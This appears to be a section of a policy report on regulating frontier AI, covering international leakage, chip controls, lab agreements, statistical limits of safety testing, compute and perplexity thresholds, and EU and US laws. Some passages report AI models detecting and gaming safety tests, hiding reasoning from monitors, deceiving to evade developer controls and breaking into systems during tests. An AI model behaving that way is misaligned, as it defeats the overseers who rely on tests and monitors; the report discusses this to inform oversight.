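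Those incentives can fail. Suppose, for example, that four countries each have a quarter of the world's people and AI development. A safety rule would cost each country $6 billion a year and reduce the expected harm to the world by $40 billion.

| What happens | Cost to the country | Benefit to its own people | Benefit to the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| It regulates alone and no developers leave | $6 billion | $10 billion | $40 billion |
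| It regulates alone and half of the development moves abroad | $6 billion | $5 billion | $20 billion |
| All four regulate | $6 billion | $40 billion | $160 billion |

Leakage means that a rule that would otherwise be worthwhile leaves the country worse off, although the world still benefits. An agreement among the four countries would solve this problem, because developers couldn't avoid the rules by moving and each country would benefit from the others' rules.

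A country can limit leakage by regulating the models companies sell there, wherever they trained them. A developer that moved its computers abroad would still have to pass the country's tests to sell to customers there. This could prevent a good deal of fraud or bad medical advice. But it would not protect the country from a virus that someone abroad designed with a model the country had banned. For this reason, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that national regulation may fail to control the risks even inside the country that adopts it.

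Large markets sometimes set rules for everyone else, because companies prefer to make one product that satisfies the strictest regulator. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold doubt that the United States or the European Union (EU) could do this for AI, since other countries have too much at stake to accept it. They don't expect the two to harmonise their rules fully either. CERRE, a research centre whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, recommends that the EU work with countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan on a common approach. A joint market would give developers a stronger reason to comply than any one of those countries could, but it would still leave out the two countries that lead AI development.

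International rules also have drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they limit national sovereignty, take a long time to negotiate and leave less room to experiment. A mistake in a global rule affects everyone, whereas countries that set their own rules can learn from each other's mistakes.

### The argument that regulation helps China

American officials often object that safety rules would give China the lead. According to Lawfare, Vice President JD Vance warned that Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI if the United States paused, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". OpenAI told the US government in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030.

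The objection is serious because American rules do not bind Chinese developers, and if the first country to build AGI gained lasting military dominance, even a short delay could matter for decades. How much a delay matters depends on the size of the lead. A two-month test would leave a country with an eight-month lead six months ahead, but would put a country with a one-month lead a month behind.

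Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that giving up safety rules would not bring the security that supporters of deregulation promise. He argues that leads in AI do not last, citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9% to 2% in 13 months. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because scores can converge when both systems are close to the top of a test, and a developer's best model may be unreleased.

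If China can match an American model within months, a temporary lead is a poor reason to skip safety work. But an American rule that keeps a dangerous capability off the market would also protect people for only those few months, unless China had a similar rule. Fast imitation therefore strengthens the case for an agreement between the two countries over a race or regulation by one country.

Abiri also argues that good rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research on this concerns environmental rules, and one review he cites found that these rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. That finding may not carry over to AGI, because a factory that loses a little time to a pollution permit isn't in a race with one winner.

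His argument about security is more persuasive. Dropping checks on orders for synthetic DNA, or on whether a model helps people make weapons, gives terrorists and hostile governments access to dangerous abilities that American companies developed. Similarly, if a rule to protect model weights delays a developer by one month but prevents a rival from stealing a model that is six months ahead, the rule preserves the lead. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) likewise treats risk management as a core part of a competitive national strategy.

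Katzke and Futerman argue that the power used to justify a race to superintelligence also makes the race more dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, a country about to lose has a reason to attack before its rival finishes. They also argue that racing would raise the risk of losing control of the technology and would undermine liberal democracy.

### Chips as leverage

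A country can't make laws for its rival, but it may control something the rival needs. The United States restricts China's access to advanced AI chips, but Chinese developers could get around the restrictions by renting chips in other countries' data centres. The United States has tried to stop this leakage with a rule that, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

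The effect could be large. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2026 that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely.

In Tan's model, a delay of that kind is useful if the leader spends it on safety. A leader that was sure its rival could not deploy soon would wait for a prize of 3.75 instead of 1.25. But chip controls limit only the rival, so the leader could use the time to go faster instead. They also do nothing about a race between two American companies.

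Chip controls can also provoke the country they are meant to restrain. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are. This was only a simulation, but the reasoning is plausible because a country that expects to fall permanently behind has less to lose. Controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips, which would reduce American leverage.

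The United States might get more from the controls by offering to relax them in return for safety commitments it could verify. That would give China something to gain from restraint, as prize-sharing does. If China expects the controls to stay whatever it does, the controls can slow Chinese developers but give them no reason to be careful.

### Agreements between laboratories

Developers could also try to stop the race themselves. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. The limits would rise over time, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Developers would also need to agree on how to measure ability.

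In the example of two firms, an agreement to test first would raise each firm's expected profit from $17.5 million to $22.5 million and make the public safer. But each firm could gain another $8 million by breaking the agreement while its rival kept to it, so a promise without a penalty would probably fail. Such a promise has a better chance in a stag hunt, where a developer will keep its word if it is confident that the others will too.

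An agreement between developers to hold back better models for safety is suspicious because it would also raise their profits. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and such an agreement can look a lot like a cartel. Companies would also earn more if they agreed to delay a safe and useful model so that they could keep selling their old ones, and they would have a strong incentive to call the delay a safety measure.

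A safety motive may not protect an agreement between laboratories from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court held that an association's ban on competitive bidding was illegal, rejecting its argument that such bidding would lead to unsafe engineering. Laboratories could argue that their agreement is different because it sets a safety standard and does not set prices. A lawyer might well accept that argument for shared tests, but a cap on a product's capabilities restricts competition much more directly.

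Economic theory doesn't settle whether more competition between AGI developers is better. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that once the market is large enough, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Mergers or binding commitments make society better off under some conditions. Under others they may not, and fewer competitors can mean higher prices and slower progress on useful products. An antitrust authority would therefore sometimes allow a dangerous race to continue if it blocked every agreement, or protect a cartel if it accepted every claim about safety.

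Congress could write a narrow exemption, as Friedman suggests for developers that share the cost of accidents. The exemption might allow agreements on tests, safeguards and the timing of dangerous releases, but not on prices or customers, and let new developers join on the same terms. A public body could also set the limit itself after hearing from developers. They would then be following a rule instead of making a private deal, and the government could fine any developer that broke the rule.

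An agreement among American laboratories would leave out foreign ones, and possibly new American companies. If an outsider were years behind, the members could wait safely. If it were only a few months behind and would not stop, they would have to either break the agreed limit or let the outsider deploy first.

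## What a regulator can verify and promise

A public regulator that set a limit for American laboratories would have to judge whether a developer's safeguards were good enough before letting the developer go further. To do that, it would need evidence of how the model behaves and a way to measure the model's capabilities. Developers would also have to believe that the regulator would act on its findings.

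### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that it passes n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. If that chance is below 5%, a clean record would be surprising, so a regulator who sees one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is lower than p. Setting (1 − p)^n to 0.05 and solving gives approximately

p = 3 / n

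| Trials with no failure | Failure rate the regulator can rule out | Failures still possible each day, at 1 billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

Three million short conversations at a cent each would cost $30,000. If each trial were a long task for an AI agent and cost $100, the total would be $300 million. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed from 3 million to about 4.7 million.

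A failure rate of one in a million may be acceptable for bad tax advice, but even one failure is too many if it causes a catastrophe. If people will use a model a trillion times and the total chance of catastrophe must stay below 0.1%, the chance per use must be below 1 in 1,000 trillion. Showing this would take 3,000 trillion trials without a failure.

Engineers in other fields combine safeguards because they can't test directly for very rare failures. Nobody could fly a new airliner for three billion hours to show that it fails catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. If two independent safeguards each miss one dangerous event in 1,000, together they miss one in a million, and 3,000 trials of each are roughly enough to check this. But if a shared weakness defeats both safeguards once in 10,000 events, the combined miss rate is about a hundred times higher than calculated. An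 AI model capable enough to get past one safeguard may well get past the other for the same reason.

### Why tests of AI fall short of the formula

The formula assumes independent trials. A tester who writes 1,000 scenarios and rewords each one 3,000 times has run 3 million trials, but if the model responds the same way to every rewording of a scenario, those trials provide only as much evidence as 1,000 independent ones. The regulator could then rule out failure rates of 0.3% or higher, but not lower ones.

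Trials also have to resemble real use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that tests may leave out the tools, users, permissions and combinations of software that determine how a system behaves in real use. If 1% of real use is unlike anything in the tests, the overall failure rate could be as high as 1%, however many tests the model passes. Governments and experts increasingly agree that they must close this "evaluation gap", according to the OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*.

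Criminals make the average failure rate even less informative because they look for failures. If a safeguard fails at random once in a million attempts, someone who scripts a million attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

Some models can also detect when they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models were doing this and exploiting loopholes in tests more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported that Chinese models had nearly caught up with American ones in this respect within a few months. A model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test could pass 3 million trials without revealing much about how it behaves with customers.

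Testers could instead look inside the model. Anthropic's interpretability team has built tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and the company uses monitors based on them. But in December 2026 the team said the tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) also explains why the older method of reading a model's answers and written reasoning may catch less in future. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

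Even a good monitor creates a lot of work for reviewers. Suppose a model misbehaves 1,000 times in a billion uses, and a monitor catches 900 of those cases but also raises a false alarm once in every 1,000 harmless uses. They would have to find the 900 real cases among about a million alarms.

Tests are much better at showing that a model can do something dangerous than that it cannot. If a model writes a working cyberattack once, the regulator knows it has the ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that one success is little evidence of when the model would try or how reliably it would succeed. If the model fails, it might still have succeeded with a better prompt or more computing power. Adding safeguards is a sensible response to an inconclusive test. Several companies did this for new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make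 biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The same publication describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait for firm evidence leave people exposed. More testing eases the dilemma for common failures. For very rare ones, the evidence may never arrive in time, so a regulator has to decide who bears the burden of proof.

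### Compute as a legal threshold

A law also has to define which models it covers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 training operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

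In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) noted that the total includes the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text. The pseudonymous writer called this bad news for proposed treaties that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Another forum member, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed the threshold, since the company said only "most". A law that covered only those largest models would still miss others that were at the frontier when Anthropic released them.

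Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10^25, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of Kaplan's article. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by around 400% a year. If that lets developers build an equally capable model with a fifth of the compute each year, a tenfold cut in the threshold would offset about 17 months of improvement.

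Ball mainly objects that the same threshold eventually catches too many models. As computing gets cheaper, small firms with ordinary products cross a threshold meant for frontier models, and may be unable to afford the paperwork. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it use more compute when it answers, which a threshold based on training compute doesn't count. Ball would instead regulate frontier companies, including all their models and internal practices. This avoids arguments over each model update, but the law would still need some test of which companies are at the frontier.

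Regulators have no perfect measure to replace compute. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale on which each unit marks the same improvement, the way each degree Celsius marks the same rise in temperature. A benchmark score, for example, measures something related to capability but may distort it badly.

### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI suggests perplexity as a better measure. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction.

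Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks that modern AI mostly draws on the intelligence a model acquires in pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict a huge body of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he therefore proposes perplexity as a measure that developers could compare and use in shared safety standards. Each limit that Altman and Brockman proposed could then be a level of loss that developers agree not to go below for now.

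Perplexity sums up a wide range of abilities in one number, and it keeps falling after models have mastered the usual benchmarks. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which they reward a model for good results, so it could give early warning of abilities nobody has tested for. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR called it a natural thing to track and limit.

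Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three problems with making it a limit. First, it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. These are the figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from an index that combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
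| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through the more capable o3.

Second, a developer can make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, for example by changing how a training run winds down. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so the product need not get worse. A developer could look worse on a capability index only by selling a worse product or lying about its results.

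Third, a cap on pretraining would push developers towards heavy reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous because a badly chosen reward can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated safety audits, misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for its smallest recent model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for its largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan concedes that this is weak evidence, since Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising tests. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that better pretraining lets models reason more without writing it down. Kaplan accepts that this happens but expects better pretraining to improve the monitors too.

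A cap could still slow progress considerably. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that open-weight models with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for closed models under a cap, a year's progress would take about 23 months. Ivanov isn't sure it would, because developers would put more effort into methods the cap didn't restrict.

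Comparing companies is also hard. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, but one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200. The first has a loss of 0.4 per token and the second 0.5, though both have a loss of 0.1 per character. A regulator could fix this by specifying the unit, but it would also have to choose the text and keep it out of the training data. Mowshowitz welcomes the measure as one of several but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen text was small.

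Perplexity therefore looks more useful as a warning than as a legal limit. Kaplan would keep it as a warning and add capability scores measured after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly recommends paying attention to how much of the work of building new models AI does. A law that applied whenever any one of several measures crossed its threshold would be harder to avoid, because a developer would have to stay below every threshold, but it would also cover more harmless models.

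### Expertise and speed

An agency has to hire people who can judge such measurements, and it competes for them with the companies it regulates. At $300,000 a person, the $10 million that Congress allowed the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would pay for 33 specialists and leave almost nothing for computers.

The agency must also keep up with the best models, which improve from month to month, while major laws take years. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures. A six-month review of Claude Mythos Preview that began in April 2026 would have ended in October, after Anthropic released Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

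A regulator that examines only released models may miss a developer's strongest one. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the capability index in November 2026, while its best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when firms shape the rules that govern them for their own benefit. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because the state can give them things they can't get alone, such as subsidies or barriers to new competitors. They tend to succeed because a few firms with a lot at stake organise more easily than millions of people who each have little at stake.

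Suppose a rule costs 100 million people $5 each and gains five companies $60 million each. In total, the public loses $500 million and the companies gain $300 million. Each company could spend tens of millions on lobbying and still profit, while few people would read a draft bill to save $5.

Companies that capture a regulator can get rules that are too weak, or strict rules that mostly hurt their rivals. A safety procedure that costs every developer $20 million a year costs a company with $50 billion in sales 0.04% of its revenue, and one with $100 million in sales 20%. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold write that governments also use AI rules to compete with one another, and that companies exploit this. A company can threaten to leave a strict country, or ask for one uniform rule because complying with many is costly.

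A draft bill by Anthropic that leaked in 2026 shows how hard regulatory capture is to diagnose. The bill was stronger in some ways than the FRONTIER Act, a proposal in Congress, and weaker in others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that it would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than nothing. Yet Anthropic also wants a lower compute threshold, which would bring more models under the rules, including its own and those of smaller rivals. A company could make that request to improve safety or to hamper its competitors. Motives are hard to prove, so it makes more sense to ask whether the rule reduces harm enough to justify the burden it places on everyone, including new companies.

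### Threats that a regulator won't carry out

Even a skilled and honest agency can have trouble enforcing its own decisions. If a model would bring benefits of 50 and do harm of 80, the regulator should keep it off the market. But suppose it is already on sale, and hospitals and businesses have rebuilt their work around it, so switching to something else would cost them 40.

| | Never released | Released and left alone | Released, then withdrawn |
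|---|---|---|---|
| Future benefits | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Future harm | 0 | −80 | 0 |
| Cost of switching | 0 | 0 | −40 |
| Total | 0 | −30 | −40 |

Withdrawing the model would now cost 40 and avoid a net harm of 30, so a regulator that cares only about the public would not withdraw it. A developer that foresees this has no reason to fear the threat of withdrawal, and has a reason to make customers depend on the model as quickly as possible. If the cost of switching grows by 5 a month, the threat stops being credible after six months, so an eight-month review would finish too late.

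A limited release helps because less can go wrong and fewer people come to depend on the model. If 5% of the eventual users take part, society loses 1.5 if they keep the model and 2 if the regulator withdraws it, assuming both losses are proportional to the number of users. The regulator would therefore still rather let them keep it. But it has good reason to refuse a wider release, which would raise the loss from 1.5 to 30. The two-stage approval policy can therefore rely on a threat not to expand access, even where a threat to withdraw the model is not credible.

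The US government has used this kind of restriction. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, at the government's request, first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" while officials assessed it, then released it to the public on 9 July 2026. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber abilities. Both restrictions were temporary, so neither shows that a government would permanently withdraw a model that millions of people relied on.

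Developers have to trust the regulator's promises too. Suppose a regulator offers approval worth 50 to a developer that spends 30 on safeguards. Once the developer has spent the money, the regulator could demand that it spend another 40, and the developer would agree because approval is worth more than 40. It would then have spent 70 to gain 50. A developer that expects this will not build the safeguards.

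### Binding the regulator

A legislature can take the decision away from the regulator by writing the consequence into law, for example by making every approval expire unless the developer shows new evidence of safety. In the numerical example, withdrawing a harmful model would cost society 40, compared with 30 for leaving it in use. A law requiring withdrawal would be worth having if it deterred more than a quarter of harmful releases.

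The drawback of a binding rule is that the regulator must follow it even when it is wrong. A legislature that had fixed the threshold at 10^26 operations and made it hard to amend would now be stuck with it. It is safer to bind the regulator to procedures, such as who must review a model and by when, and keep the technical measures easy to change.

Another option is to make withdrawal cheaper by requiring developers to keep an older model running or let customers move their data easily. The cost of switching might then fall from 40 to 20. Withdrawal would be worthwhile, so the threat would be credible without any special law.

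An independent agency whose leaders serve fixed terms can also make threats more believable. Officials who give half as much weight to the cost of switching would count it as 20 and withdraw the model. For similar reasons, governments let central banks fight inflation without asking politicians first. But independence from politicians doesn't protect an agency from industry influence, and an agency that nobody can overrule may keep useful products off the market for years.

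Outside auditors can supply expertise that the agency lacks. Ball proposes that the government license and oversee private certifiers. Developers who opted in would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Competing certifiers could try different methods and might keep up with the technology better than one central regulator, which Ball thinks would adapt too slowly.

Developers may shop for a lenient certifier. If each of five certifiers has an independent 10% chance of passing a dangerous model by mistake, a developer that tries all five has a 41% chance of getting it passed. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but the simplest fix is for the regulator to assign the certifier. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Duflo and colleagues in 2013, environmental auditors reported factories' pollution more truthfully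 when they were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks, and the factories then polluted less.

Auditors who see only finished products will miss the strongest internal models. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has also suggested a waiting period of some days before a developer uses a new internal model for AI research. That would give evaluators time to work before the company's own researchers came to depend on the model, when stopping is easiest.

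### What a certificate can truthfully state

An auditor or agency should word its findings no more strongly than the evidence justifies, because customers, insurers and courts may rely on them. Good records or tests can support each claim on the left, but people may wrongly infer the claim beside it.

| A policy can support | A policy cannot support |
|---|---|
| The developer followed its stated procedure | The procedure was good enough |
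| The model had no failure in these tests | This model will not cause a catastrophe |
| In uses like these 3,000 independent trials, the failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000 | The failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 wherever people use the model |
| The testers could not get the model to help make a weapon | Nobody can get the model to help make a weapon |
| The monitors found no hidden misbehaviour | There was no hidden misbehaviour |
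| Training took fewer than 10^26 operations | The model is less capable than those above the threshold |
| The regulator will not allow a wider release without new evidence | The regulator will withdraw any model that proves harmful, however many people depend on it |

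## What existing laws and pending bills correct

The AI laws now in force mostly require developers to publish how they manage risks and to report serious incidents. That gives auditors something to check. But the laws rarely make developers pay for harm to strangers, and developers don't need approval to release a frontier model. Three proposals in the US Congress would let officials block dangerous models, and one of them would also create new liability.

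These are the main rules, compared on five points from the earlier chapters:

| Rule | Does the developer pay for harm? | Does it produce information? | Can it stop a release? | Does it deal with losses beyond the firm's assets? | Does it reach activity abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | No, only fines | Yes | Yes, but without prior approval | Only by prevention | Yes, for models sold in the EU |
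| California's SB 53 (in force) | No, only fines | Yes | No | No | Only through business in California |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No, only fines | Yes | No | No | Only through business in New York |
| White House accord (voluntary) | No | Probably, from 2027 | No | No | Only through the companies that signed |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Mainly fines | Yes | Yes | Only by prevention | Through the US market |
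| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Mainly a licensing law | Yes | Yes, approval comes first | Only by prevention | Through the US market |
| SAFE AI Act (proposed) | Yes, for some harms | Yes | Yes | Mainly by prevention | Through the US market |
| Public Citizen's lawsuit | No | Possibly, through evidence in court | Only if the plaintiffs win | Only by prevention | Only through the companies sued |

"Prevention" here means that officials or a judge could stop a model before it caused a loss nobody could pay for. It does nothing for the victims if officials or the judge allow a dangerous model.

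### Europe's duties for general-purpose models

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, to keep technical documentation, with some exceptions for open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model carries such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold, so the systemic-risk duties probably cover the frontier Claude models that Anthropic trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

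The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also tell a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it for refusing. But developers don't need permission to release a model, so hospitals and businesses may already depend on it by the time the Commission acts.

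The maximum fine depends on the developer's revenue, not the damage, and the money doesn't go to the victims, who have to rely on other laws for compensation. The EU's revised product liability rules, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and make its producer strictly liable for injuries caused by a defect. A victim still has to show that the model was defective. In 2025 the Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in AI cases.

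The Act applies to models sold in the EU, wherever the developer trained them. It does much less about models that a company uses only internally, even though some of the harm described earlier happened before release.

Some evidence suggests that companies changed what they promised. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's voluntary code for complying with the new duties, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and Meta refused to sign. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. But agreement on these documents doesn't show that they prevent accidents, and four months of enforcement is too short to judge whether the fines deter anyone.

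### European sandboxes

Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires EU countries to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which developers can try out AI systems under a plan agreed with the authorities. A participant that follows the plan in good faith can't be fined under the Act for what happens in the sandbox, but still owes damages to anyone it hurts. The authorities can suspend a trial if they find a serious risk that the developer can't reduce.

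Article 60 covers trials of high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox. A company testing software that screens job applicants, for example, generally needs an approved plan and the consent of the people taking part. The trial can last six months and be extended once, by up to another six. The company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

These conditions resemble the limited release that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend, which also requires that a test do no irreversible harm. But both articles deal with trials that a developer chooses to run. A company can release a general-purpose model to millions of people on the first day without entering a sandbox.

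European lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, and to give countries more time to set up their sandboxes. They did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

### California and New York

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and allowed the state to sue them, but the governor vetoed it. Partly because of the controversy over that bill, later state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025).

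California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the main result. Senator Scott Wiener's office called it a first-in-the-nation transparency requirement for the largest AI companies when he expanded the bill in July 2025 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, risks that Europe's rules mostly don't cover.

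The weakness is that each company writes the framework it has to follow. A developer that promises 3 million trials and runs 2 million has broken the law, but one that promises "appropriate testing" and runs 300 may not have. Companies therefore have a reason to promise little, so the law's effect depends heavily on how much detail California demands. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists this among the choices the state has to make early on.

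California's penalties are also small. Suppose a company with $50 billion in revenue saves $100 million by skipping legally required tests. California's SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is 1% of the saving. The maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, so the expected fine would exceed the saving if the chance of paying it were above 1 in 15. Concern for its reputation and the risk of lawsuits may still lead the company to run the tests, but California's fine adds little incentive.

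The state laws define an incident in a way that leaves out many near misses. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that these laws generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, although they also cover some cases in which a model deceives people to evade its developer's controls. Nobody was hurt when Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, so a similar case might not count. A federal draft from June 2026 didn't require actual harm, but it left out the deception cases. A good definition would include those cases and also cover near misses that cause no harm.

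Another gap is that the state laws define a catastrophic risk by the harm from a single incident. In California, that means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. If a model helped 60 people each fatally poison one victim, the total would pass 50 deaths but no single incident would. The Future of Life Institute's model bill avoids this by adding up deaths over a year.

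New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it can't have changed much yet. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban.

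Developers have published frameworks under SB 53, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had safety frameworks before the law existed, so publication is weak evidence that the law made anyone more careful. Incident reports would be better evidence, but companies file them confidentially, and the state's first public summary isn't due until 2027. Ziosi and colleagues write that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They see SB 53 mainly as a way to collect evidence for future policy, and by that standard it could succeed even if it prevented no accidents.

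### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Under the timetable Reuters reported in December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

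The accord's main advantage is speed. The companies will have had about three months to hire auditors, which is quicker than Congress could pass a law. But the accord sets no fines for companies that break it. A company with $50 billion in revenue can easily promise a $20 million audit. The audit matters most when the auditor has doubts about a product, and the company would find it much harder to hold back a product worth $500 million because of those doubts.

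Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other groups made a similar objection to earlier voluntary commitments in a letter to Senate leaders. They argued that companies decide how much such commitments cover, and asked Congress to set binding standards and require independent audits (ARI, 2026).

### Three proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts have a similar structure. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They differ in who does the testing and in what a developer must show:

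| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models? | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Must the government approve each release first? | No | Yes | No general licence, but models must meet its standards |
| Are there binding federal safety standards? | No | Approval is required for release | Yes |
| Is there new liability for unintended actions? | Not a main feature | Not a main feature | Yes |

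The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original version in July 2026, and it went to two House committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Developers would have had to publish a report on each new frontier model, and a breach could have brought a fine of up to $1 million a day, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). In the earlier example, a company that skipped $100 million of tests would have lost money if it had been fined the full amount for more than 100 days.

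Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The new version sets no binding federal standards, so verifiers would presumably have to judge a developer largely by its own plans. That would improve on SB 53 because an outsider would check whether the developer followed its plans, but a developer with weak plans could still pass.

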